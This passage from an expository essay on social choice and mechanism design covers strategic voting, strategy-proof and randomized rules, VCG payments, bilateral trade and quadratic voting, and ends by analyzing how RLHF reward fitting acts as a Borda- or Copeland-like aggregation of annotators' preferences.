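Dowding and van Hees think democrats shouldn't worry about manipulation. They argue first that much of it is sincere. Some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore in 2000 because they thought Nader couldn't win, and they did want Gore to beat George W. Bush. They were no more dishonest than someone who buys beer because they can't afford champagne. Ann's vote for the library is sincere in this sense, because she is trying to get the library.

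An insincere manipulator votes for one thing to obtain another. Suppose a committee of four keeps its old rules unless one option gets more first-place votes than any other. Two members want reform A, one wants reform B, and the fourth wants the old rules. If the fourth member votes for reform B, the reforms tie and the old rules stay. Dowding and van Hees prove that some voting rules never require such insincerity, because any group that can manipulate the result can do so by voting for the option it wants. One such rule is plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins.

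They also argue that the chance to vote strategically encourages citizens to learn how their voting system works and what other people want. They blame unequal information, not the voting rule, when some voters are better at strategy than others.

This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, and it suits an election meant to settle a disagreement. It is less helpful to an ethical judge who treats votes as evidence of what people want, since Gore's total doesn't show how many of his voters preferred Nader. The reply about information is also weaker than it looks, because Ann could vote well under a strategy-proof rule without knowing anything about Cat. A rule that isn't strategy-proof is therefore partly responsible for informed voters' advantage.

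### Two options, or a median

With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is also the only rule for two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But when there are more than two options, someone has to cut the list to two, and that person can have as much power as an agenda-setter.

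A voting rule can also make honesty everyone's best strategy if we restrict the profiles. The five residents with single-peaked preferences about the park's budget have favourite amounts of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $50,000. If the town asks for their favourites and spends the median, $30,000, nobody can gain by lying. The resident who wants $20,000 would like to lower the median, but reporting $10,000 doesn't change it, and reporting $40,000 raises it to $40,000. If the town spent the average instead, which is $32,000, the resident who wants $30,000 could get exactly that by reporting $20,000.

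Moulin, who suggested adding a phantom voter to make an even electorate odd, showed in 1980 that a town can also use phantoms to adjust the median while keeping honesty everyone's best strategy. Each phantom votes for a fixed amount, and the town takes the median of all the votes, real and phantom. With two phantoms at $10,000 and two at $50,000, the result is the ordinary median. With three at $10,000 and one at $50,000, it is the second-lowest favourite, $20,000, so a town that prefers to spend less can choose lower phantom votes. Moulin proved that if a rule for single-peaked preferences uses only people's favourites, treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences and is strategy-proof, it must take this form, with one phantom fewer than there are people.

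The town can't make preferences single-peaked by rejecting ballots that aren't. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, that would only force people with other preferences to misreport them. The median also depends only on the order of people's favourites, so it doesn't reflect how much anyone has at stake.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Letting a voting rule use chance adds some ways to make honesty everyone's best strategy, but not many. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options. He called such a rule strategy-proof if honesty always gives a voter the highest expected utility, for any von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that fit their ranking.

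The maximal lottery for Ann, Ben and Cat, which gives each building a one-third chance, fails this test. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for the park, 0.8 for the library and 0 for the clinic. If she ranks them honestly, her expected utility is 0.6. If she ranks the library first instead, it beats both other buildings by 2 to 1 and wins for certain, which gives her 0.8.

Gibbard describes two schemes that make honesty every voter's best strategy. One draws a ballot at random and chooses whatever it ranks first. Ann's ballot then matters only if the town draws it, in which case she wants it to name her favourite. The other draws two options at random and lets the majority choose between them. Gibbard proved that, if ballots don't allow ties, every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or have at most two possible winners.

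The second kind can produce results that nobody wants. If the town's list also included an empty lot and a rubbish tip, the town would have a 1 in 10 chance of having to choose between those two. If we require that an option never win when everyone prefers some other option, and there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, which give each voter a fixed probability of deciding alone.

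A random dictatorship can give every voter the same chance of deciding, so it is fairer than an ordinary dictatorship. But if 99 residents wanted the clinic and one wanted a statue of himself, the town would have a 1% chance of building the statue. A random dictatorship can also miss a good compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only residents, and Ben's utilities are now 1 for the clinic, 0.8 for the library and 0 for the park. Drawing a ballot gives each an expected utility of 0.5, although the library would give both 0.8. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, every strategy-proof rule sometimes produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another, unless one fixed person decides every time.

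### Rules that are hard to exploit

A rule might still be safe in practice if voters couldn't work out how to manipulate it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, studied a voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular candidate to win. For the Borda count and several other rules, a simple method finds a ballot that achieves this if one exists. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no remaining candidate can take the next place, no ballot this voter could cast would make the favourite win.

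This method fails for a rule that chess federations use to break ties. Each candidate's score is the number of rivals they beat, and ties go to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. Helping your favourite can therefore also help a rival who has beaten your favourite. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot under this rule is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

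A quick method for any one NP-complete problem would give us a quick method for every problem in NP, so P, the class of problems we can solve quickly, would equal NP. This protection therefore depends on the two classes being different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

Even if P and NP differ, the result guarantees only that some elections are hard to manipulate, not that typical ones are. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of the single transferable vote with one winner, which is also NP-hard to manipulate. A known method finds every candidate a single voter could elect, and its running time grows by a factor of about 1.62 for each extra candidate. Ten extra candidates multiply the running time by about 124, and in experiments the method was often fast even with hundreds of candidates. Under the Borda count, it is NP-hard for two voters to work out how to manipulate the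 result together, but a fast method finds a manipulation that needs at most one more voter than the minimum.

Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved more generally that, unless a rule is very close to one that nobody can manipulate, a randomly chosen profile has a significant chance of being open to manipulation. Real preferences aren't random, but the patterns in them often make manipulation easier to compute. A computational barrier would in any case be unfair, since it would stop Ann sooner than a political party with its own analysts.

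### How often do people vote strategically?

In a large election, one person can rarely change the result by lying. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a wide class of rules and under certain assumptions about how votes vary, a group's chance of being able to manipulate a large election is low if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of voters (1,000 for a million voters) and high if it is much larger. Most strategic voting in national elections therefore matters only because many people do it at once.

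Estimates of how many people vote strategically depend heavily on the definition. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) fitted a model of voter behaviour to results from Japanese general elections. The model assumes that nobody votes for their least favourite candidate. A 2009 version of the paper explains that the model detects strategic voting from the way the same preferences can lead to different results, depending on which candidates people expect to do well. Kawai and Watanabe estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite. The second figure can be so low because a strategic voter whose favourite has a good chance has no reason to switch.

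*Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* uses a survey taken after a Spanish election to infer how strategic voters would have voted if they had been sincere, and estimates that about 2.19% of votes were strategic. In Britain, Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* cites polling before the 2024 general election in which 19% of voters intended to vote mainly to keep another party out. This much higher figure measures stated intentions, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates from Japan and Spain.

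Even a few switched votes in the right places can matter. In 2024, the Labour Party doubled its seats while its share of the vote rose by only 1.6 points. *The most disproportionate UK election* attributes part of this to tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, which increased where voters thought the local race was close. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026* (2026) calls tactical voting commonplace in Britain and notes signs in recent by-elections that voters on both sides of politics now do it.

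*Who Votes More Strategically* compares how people in a large Canadian survey voted with how they rated the parties, leaders and local candidates. Richer and better-educated people voted more strategically. If that is generally true, people with less money and education are more likely to use their votes on candidates who can't win, even though every vote counts the same.

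## Can payments and well-designed rules align private incentives with the common choice?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to voting rules that don't charge voters for false ballots. A town could instead charge residents whenever the preferences they report change the result. Leonid Hurwicz developed this kind of idea into mechanism design, the general theory of how to design rules that produce a desired result.

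The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the background to the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. In 1960 Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The messages can be ballots or bids, and the outcome can include payments. In 1972 he introduced incentive compatibility, which means that people do best by reporting their preferences honestly. His version required honesty to be a dominant strategy, which makes the mechanism strategy-proof. A weaker version, called Bayesian, requires only that honesty give each person the best result on average, assuming that the others are honest and that everyone knows how likely the others are to have various preferences.

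### The revelation principle

A designer could invent endless kinds of auctions, ballots and bargaining procedures, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. By this principle, if some mechanism has an equilibrium with a certain result, then a mechanism in which people simply report their preferences can produce the same result, with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

To prove it, suppose that in the original equilibrium a person with preferences *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). In the new mechanism, people report their preferences to a clerk, who sends the corresponding messages in the old one. If Ann's preferences are *t* and she reports *t*′, the clerk sends *m*(*t*′). She could have sent that message herself before, and she had no reason to, because *m*(*t*) was her best choice. So she has no reason to lie to the clerk. ∎

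Take an auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays their own bid. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, both bidding half their value is an equilibrium. A bidder who values the prize at $80 bids $40. In a version where bidders honestly report their values, she reports $80 and a clerk bids $40 for her.

Gibbard stated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists extended it later in the decade. It is especially useful for proving impossibility results, because if no mechanism that gives people reason to report their preferences honestly can achieve a goal, no other mechanism can either.

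### Paying for the park

Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people would understate how much they wanted a public good, such as clean air, to avoid paying for it. Until about 1970 most economists believed this made it impossible to provide the right amount of such goods. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then showed how payments could make honesty a dominant strategy, using an idea that William Vickrey had applied to auctions in 1961. Their method is now called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It assumes that people want to maximise the value they get from the chosen option minus what they pay.

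Suppose the figures in the town's welfare table are the dollar amounts each resident would pay for each building:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The town asks for these values and chooses the building with the highest reported total. In the words of Endriss (2025), in *Mechanism Design*, each person then pays the "sum of the losses in value she causes for others". If *x*\* is the chosen option and *v*ⱼ(*x*) is the value person *j* reports for option *x*, person *i* pays

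maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*).

The town chooses the park. Without Ann, it would have chosen the clinic, which is worth 12 to Ben and Cat together, while the park is worth only 6 to them. Ann pays the difference, which is 6. Without Ben, the park would still have beaten the clinic, 13 to 9, so he pays nothing. Without Cat, the park and library would have tied at 11, so she pays nothing either.

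Ann's report affects which building the town chooses, but Ben's and Cat's reports determine what each building would cost her. The park costs her 6, the library 3 and the clinic nothing. She would be left with 9 − 6 = 3 from the park, 5 − 3 = 2 from the library, or 1 from the clinic, so no lie can leave her with more than 3.

The same reasoning works for any values. Ann's result is always her own value for the chosen building, plus the values the others reported for it, minus an amount she can't affect (here 12). She therefore wants the building for which her true value plus the others' reported values is highest, and reporting honestly makes the town choose that building. This holds even if Ben and Cat are lying, so she doesn't need to guess what they will report.

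### The money left over

If the town returned Ann's $6 to the residents in equal shares, each would get $2. But Ben could then raise his share to $2.33 by reporting that the clinic was worth 5 to him instead of 4, because the park would still win and Ann would pay $7.

A rebate preserves honesty if it depends only on what other people report, as *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. For example, the town could give each resident a third of what the mechanism would have collected if only the other two had taken part. Ann would get $0.67 and Ben and Cat $1.33 each, leaving $2.67. The residents would have to waste that money or send it somewhere else, because getting it back would influence their reports.

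Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that every strategy-proof mechanism that always maximises total value belongs to the class Groves proposed. In these mechanisms, each person ends up with the total value of the decision plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. They later proved that such mechanisms can't balance their budgets in general, so no rebate rule can always prevent a surplus or deficit.

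The two-person case is short. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding about a fountain, and each could value it at anything from −1 to 1 after paying half the cost. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the total value of the best decision when Ann's value is *a* and Ben's is *b*. It is *a* + *b* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In a Groves mechanism Ann ends up with *S*(*a*, *b*) + *g*(*b*) and Ben with *S*(*a*, *b*) + *h*(*a*). If no money enters or leaves, these must add up to *S*(*a*, *b*), so

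*S*(*a*, *b*) = −*g*(*b*) − *h*(*a*).

It follows that *S*(1, 1) + *S*(−1, −1) must equal *S*(1, −1) + *S*(−1, 1), since both sums contain the same values of *g* and *h*. But the first sum is 2 and the second is 0. ∎

One way to balance the budget is to accept a decision that sometimes has a lower total value. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) discusses Green and Laffont's mechanism, which picks one person at random, ignores that person's preferences and gives them whatever the others pay. If the draw picks Ben, the town builds the park and Ann pays him $4. If it picks Ann, the town builds the clinic, which has a lower total value, and Cat pays her $2. In a large group, ignoring one person seldom changes the decision. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) likewise concludes that the budget problem isn't very restrictive when many people take part.

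Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose Ben and Cat agree to exaggerate the clinic's value to them, reporting 12 and 16. The clinic wins with a total of 29. It would also have won without Ben, by 17 to 13, and without Cat, by 13 to 11, so neither pays anything. Ben gets a value of 4 instead of 2 and Cat gets 8 instead of 4, although the clinic's true total is the lowest of the three options. They don't need a binding contract, because neither can gain by backing out alone. The rebate described above would also pay them $2.67 each from an empty fund.

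Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, noted that any two people can help each other in this way. They added that people have less incentive to be honest in a large population, where one report rarely matters. They suggested asking only a random sample, which would make each report matter more and accomplices harder to find. The best sample size in their model grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their simulations, it was 238 out of a million people.

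### What can the town aim for?

The VCG mechanism maximises total value. A town might instead want to make its worst-off resident as well off as possible. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that payments can support very few goals if honesty must be a dominant strategy.

Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give the exact statement. Suppose there are at least three options, each person's value for each option could be any number, and every option wins for some set of values. If some system of payments makes honesty a dominant strategy, then there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, none negative and not all zero, and a constant *c*(*x*) for each option, such that the rule always chooses an option that maximises

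*w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*) − *c*(*x*).

The VCG mechanism gives everyone a weight of 1 and sets the constants to zero. A dictatorship gives one person all the weight. Other rules fall in between. For example, if the town gave Ben three times as much weight as the others, the library would win and he would pay $1.67.

If we treat the dollar values as welfare, we can see why maximin fails. It chooses the library, where the lowest value is 3, over the clinic, where the lowest is 1. If Ann instead valued the library at 12 and the clinic at 5, with everything else the same, the lowest value for the clinic would rise to 4, and maximin would choose the clinic.

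If Ben's and Cat's reports stay the same, Ann must pay the same price for a given building whatever she reports. Otherwise, she would choose the report that got her that building at the lower price. With her original values, she must be willing to accept the library, which is worth 4 more to her than the clinic, so it can cost at most 4 more. With her new values, she must be willing to accept the clinic even though the library is worth 7 more to her, so the library must cost at least 7 more. No prices can meet both requirements.

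The theorem closely resembles d'Aspremont and Gevers's result that a fair rule must add up people's welfare if we can compare their gains but not their levels of welfare. Mishra and Sen connect the two by showing that a strategy-proof rule that treats all options alike produces a ranking of the kind welfare economists had already studied, and that this ranking must follow a weighted sum. They also cite an earlier example of a rule that isn't a weighted sum with constants but is still strategy-proof when values must lie between 0 and 1. Other goals may therefore be possible if a designer knows the limits of people's values.

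### Willingness to pay as a measure of welfare

Adding up dollars is the same as adding up welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Green and Laffont assumed this in their social evaluation. Suppose the table does measure welfare, but Ben is rich and a dollar adds only a third as much to his welfare as to the others'. He would then be willing to pay three times as many dollars for each building, and the library would win, although the park produces more welfare. When we couldn't compare welfare, tripling Ben's numbers only changed the units, but here the mechanism gives him more influence because he has more money.

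Roberts's theorem allows the town to correct for this by giving Ben a weight of one third. But the town has to set the weight without using his report, since he would gain by claiming to be poor. Public records could show his income, but the town would still have to judge how much a dollar is worth to a person with that income, which is the interpersonal comparison that dollar values seemed to make unnecessary. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to a wider class of attitudes to money, with the added assumptions that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy. The rule must still maximise a weighted sum of willingness to pay.

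Someone could defend unweighted dollars by separating the choice of a building from the distribution of income. The town would build whatever people will pay most for and use taxes to help the poor. This is reasonable if the taxes exist, but without them the mechanism repeatedly favours people who already have more.

### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget, and Arrow independently constructed a similar mechanism. Their expected-externality mechanism pays each person the benefit their report is expected to bring to others, rather than the benefit it actually brings. Honesty is then each person's best choice on average, but not necessarily in every case.

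Suppose Ann and Ben each value the fountain at either 3 or −1, with equal probability, and their values are independent. They should build it unless both dislike it. If Ann reports 3, they always build it, which gives Ben an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If she reports −1, they build it only if Ben's value is 3, which gives him an average of ½ × 3 = 1.5. So Ben pays her 1 if she reports 3 and 1.5 if she reports −1, and she pays him by the same rule, so all the money stays between them.

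Before subtracting what she pays Ben, which her own report doesn't affect, Ann can expect:

| Ann's true value | If she is honest | If she lies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| −1 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Honesty is best for her in both cases, but only because she accepts the probabilities used to set the payments. If she values the fountain at 3 and is 90% sure that Ben does too, lying gives her 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2, more than the 4 she gets from honesty. The designer must therefore know what people believe about one another and set the payments to match. Savage's theory gives no reason to expect those beliefs to agree.

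Some people may also prefer not to take part. Ann's payment to Ben averages 1.25. If she dislikes the fountain, her expected payoff is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so she would be better off if the whole plan were dropped.

If everyone has to agree to a project, this problem becomes severe in large groups. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of funding a public project then falls towards zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that they could all gain. The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, since only the French villages required unanimity.

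### Buying and selling

Even two people who want to trade can't always do so efficiently. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose Ann owns a piano worth *w* thousand dollars to her and *v* thousand dollars to Ben, where *w* and *v* are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever *v* is higher than *w*.

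The VCG mechanism would achieve this by having Ben pay Ann's value, *w*, and Ann receive Ben's value, *v*. But somebody else would have to provide the difference, *v* − *w*, which averages 1/6 over all possible pairs of values. An entry fee could cover it, but then a buyer with a value near 0 or a seller with a value near 1 would expect to lose money and stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the ranges of the two values overlap and every value in each range is possible, no mechanism can realise every gain from trade while balancing its budget and giving everyone a reason to take part.

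For the piano, the best available mechanism is a simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Ann and Ben each name a price, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, over the values where a trade can occur, Ann asks for 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and Ben offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the piano is worth $300 to her and $500 to him, she asks for $450 and he offers about $417, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $200.

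They trade only when Ben's value exceeds Ann's by at least 1/4. For *d* between 0 and 1, the difference *d* = *v* − *w* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64.

Starting the integral at 0 gives the full gain of 1/6, so the mechanism achieves 27/32 of it, or about 84%. If a profit-maximising broker controlled the sale, trade would require a difference of at least 1/2 and would achieve only half of the possible gain.

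The result depends on which values the two people might have. If Ann's value could only be 1 or 4 and Ben's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would lead to every worthwhile trade.

These losses can occur even when Ann and Ben act rationally and the designer has chosen the best possible mechanism. Economists call a mechanism incentive efficient if it does as well as possible given that people must have a reason to be honest. That seems the fairer standard for judging an institution, but it also means initial ownership matters. If a town gives a public asset to someone who doesn't value it most, it can't assume that the person who does will always be able to buy it.

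### More than one equilibrium

The revelation principle guarantees an honest equilibrium, but a mechanism may also have other equilibria. In the piano game, Ann always asking for 1 and Ben always offering 0 is also an equilibrium. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price.

In 1977 Eric Maskin asked when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium gives an acceptable result. He assumed that people know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. The rule must then satisfy what is now called Maskin monotonicity, which means that an acceptable option stays acceptable unless somebody moves another option above it. This extends the property we used to prove the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that may accept several options.

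Suppose the park is the result of an equilibrium, so nobody can get something they like better by switching to another action. If preferences change without anything moving above the park in anyone's ranking, this is still true, so the same actions are still an equilibrium. Since every equilibrium must give an acceptable result, the park must still be acceptable.

Plurality voting fails this test. The Academy gives an example with seven voters, here with the town's buildings as the options:

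| Voters | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | park, library, clinic | park, library, clinic |
| 2 | library, park, clinic | library, park, clinic |
| 2 | clinic, library, park | library, park, clinic |

The park initially wins with three first places. It then rises in two rankings and falls in none, but the library now wins with four first places. So no mechanism can make the plurality winner the result of every equilibrium.

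Maskin also found that, with at least three people, monotonicity is enough if the rule accepts any option that everyone, or all but one person, ranks first. But the earlier proof still shows that a monotonic rule that must choose exactly one option has a dictator if at least three options can win and every profile is possible.

A designer can avoid this by accepting several results. For example, one monotonic rule accepts every option that can't be improved for one person without hurting another. But with Ann, Ben and Cat's original rankings, it accepts all three buildings, so custom or bargaining would have to settle which one they get.

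### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to let people express how much they care. In the basic version, voters choose between two options and can buy as many votes as they like, including fractions of a vote. Someone who buys *v* votes pays *v*² dollars, and the side with more votes wins.

Suppose the town must choose between the park and the clinic. Ann would gain 8 from the park, while Ben would gain 2 and Cat 4 from the clinic. The clinic would win an ordinary vote by 2 to 1, although the park has the higher total value. If each person thinks that one more vote raises their side's chance of winning by *q*, then someone with *D* at stake expects a net gain of *Dqv* − *v*² from buying *v* votes, which is largest at *v* = *Dq*/2. With *q* = ¼, Ann buys 1 vote, Ben ¼ and Cat ½, so the park wins by 1 to ¾.

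Pricing *v* votes at *v*² makes people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. If the price were *v*³, votes would be proportional to the square root of *D*. Ben and Cat would outvote Ann by a ratio of 3.41 to 2.83, and the clinic would win.

This argument assumes that everyone has the same chance of affecting the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, showed that this is approximately true for most voters in equilibrium. In their model, people's values are independent draws from a known distribution, and the result changes gradually when the vote is very close. They proved that the expected loss of value, as a share of what is at stake, approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

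Suppose, however, that people favour the park on average and the group is large. If the park's lead were too big for anyone to overturn, its supporters would have no reason to buy votes, and the lead would disappear. If it were very small, many opponents would try to overturn it. In equilibrium, the total lead therefore stays at about the size that only the most extreme opponent would pay to reverse. When the result changes sharply enough near a tie, the chance that an opponent this extreme exists and overturns the majority alone is roughly 1 in *N*, for *N* voters. Everyone else buys a number of votes on the order of 1/*N*.

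In a city of a million people, a typical voter would therefore buy roughly a millionth of a vote. People are unlikely to calculate so finely, and even a slight pleasure in supporting their side could influence them more than the incentives in the model.

Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion. One person who wants 100 votes must pay $10,000, but 100 people can buy one vote each for a total of $100. A rich voter could therefore save a great deal by paying friends to vote, and anyone able to register under several names could do the same by splitting their votes among those names.

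Selling votes for dollars gives the rich more influence, as the VCG mechanism does. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes versions that instead give every voter the same number of tokens, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies voters who spread a fixed budget over several issues. Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but the votes no longer show how much one person cares compared with another. Suppose Cat has 8 at stake on the clinic and 6 on a road, while Ben has 0.8 and 0.6. With 100 tokens each and an equal chance of affecting either decision, both buy 8 votes on the clinic and 6 on the road, spending 64 + 36 = 100 tokens. Setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 loses the same information about who has more at stake.

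Voters seem to like dividing points among projects. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* is a 2023 survey in which people used both ranked and cumulative ballots on a platform for allocating public budgets. Cumulative voting is related to quadratic voting, but each extra vote takes the same number of points. It was the favourite of 75%, compared with 19% for ranking. But on a scale from 0 for a complex, accurate method to 1 for a simpler, less accurate one, people's preferences averaged 0.687. This preference for simplicity counts against quadratic voting, since working out how many points each extra vote takes is harder than simply dividing points.

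## How do these limits appear when an AI model is trained on many people's judgements?

On an even simpler ballot, a person picks the better of two options. AI companies collect large numbers of such choices to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The company uses their choices to fit a reward model, which can score any answer. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, that this method treats disagreement between annotators as random error about a shared right answer. If annotators want different things, fitting the reward model combines their preferences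 into one ranking, which makes it an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it as one.

### Reward scores and the Borda count

The scores are usually fitted by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator chooses answer *y* over answer *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the answers' scores and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If *y* scores 1 higher than *z*, it is 73%.

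Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. If they compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores minimise the loss

*L*(*r*) = −Σ *P*(*y*, *z*) · log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers. The loss is large when the scores make the annotators' actual choices look improbable. Raising *r*(*y*) changes it at a rate of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y*, *z*), added up over every other answer *z*. At the lowest loss this rate is zero, so for every answer *y*,

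Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *P*(*y*, *z*).

The right side is the support *y* gets in contests against each of its rivals, which is its Borda score on a different scale. If we add ½ to both sides, we can include *y* itself in the sum on the left, because σ(0) = ½. The left side is then the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. ∎

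The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the theorem for RLHF.

Suppose a user asks whether their novel is any good, and five annotators compare a blunt answer, a hedged one and an evasive one. Three rank the answers, from best to worst, as blunt, hedged, evasive. The other two rank them hedged, evasive, blunt.

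| | Share preferring it to blunt | To hedged | To evasive | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Hedged | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Evasive | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

For the blunt answer, σ(1.24 − 1.55) + σ(1.24 − 0) = 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2, as the equation requires. The hedged answer gets the highest reward, although three out of five annotators prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people, and that its critics think this helps bland answers beat distinctive ones.

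Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescales the chances so they sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. If the model originally gave the blunt and hedged answers equally often and β is 10, it will give the hedged one about 21 times as often after training.

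The fit also gives too little weight to strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* has an example in which low-income students, who are a minority, care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, which are US federal grants for such students. The comparisons record that these students prefer answers that mention the grants, but not how much more those answers matter to them than to everyone else.

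### Majority labels and near-copies

The theorem describes an ideal case, in which the company knows the annotators' preferences for every pair of answers and can give each answer any score. Even in this case, the result depends on how the company prepares its data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This turns the method into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The blunt answer wins two, the hedged answer one and the evasive answer none, so the blunt answer now comes first.

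The ranking can also change if the data include several versions of the same answer. Suppose the company adds three paraphrases of the blunt answer, and annotators who compare two versions of it choose each half the time. Each version now has a sum of 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7, and the hedged answer has 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6. The blunt answer overtakes the hedged one, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that near-copies may be quite common among chatbot answers.

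*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so four paraphrases together count for about as much as one answer. Adding a near-copy therefore barely changes the scores. In one experiment, the model fitted with these weights gave romance the highest reward of several topics, both with and without near-copies in the data. But somebody still has to decide how to measure the distance between answers. A poor measure might treat two medical answers as near-copies when they differ only in the word "not".

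### Scores that depend on a few features

A company can't fit a separate score for every possible answer, so it needs a formula that also scores answers no annotator has seen. The simplest is a linear reward, which multiplies each of an answer's numerical features by a fixed weight and adds the results. If length were the only feature, a linear reward could favour longer answers or shorter ones, but it could never rank a medium-length answer above both a shorter and a longer one.

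In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues assumed that each annotator's preferences follow a linear formula, which avoids this problem. They proved that the fitted linear reward can still violate the Pareto principle by scoring an answer that every annotator prefers below the alternative. It can also contradict majority preferences, even when these form a consistent ranking that a linear reward could reproduce. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other loss functions.

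Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example that helps explain the failure. Here it is with numbers and with names for the features:

| | Detail | Accuracy | Value to every annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

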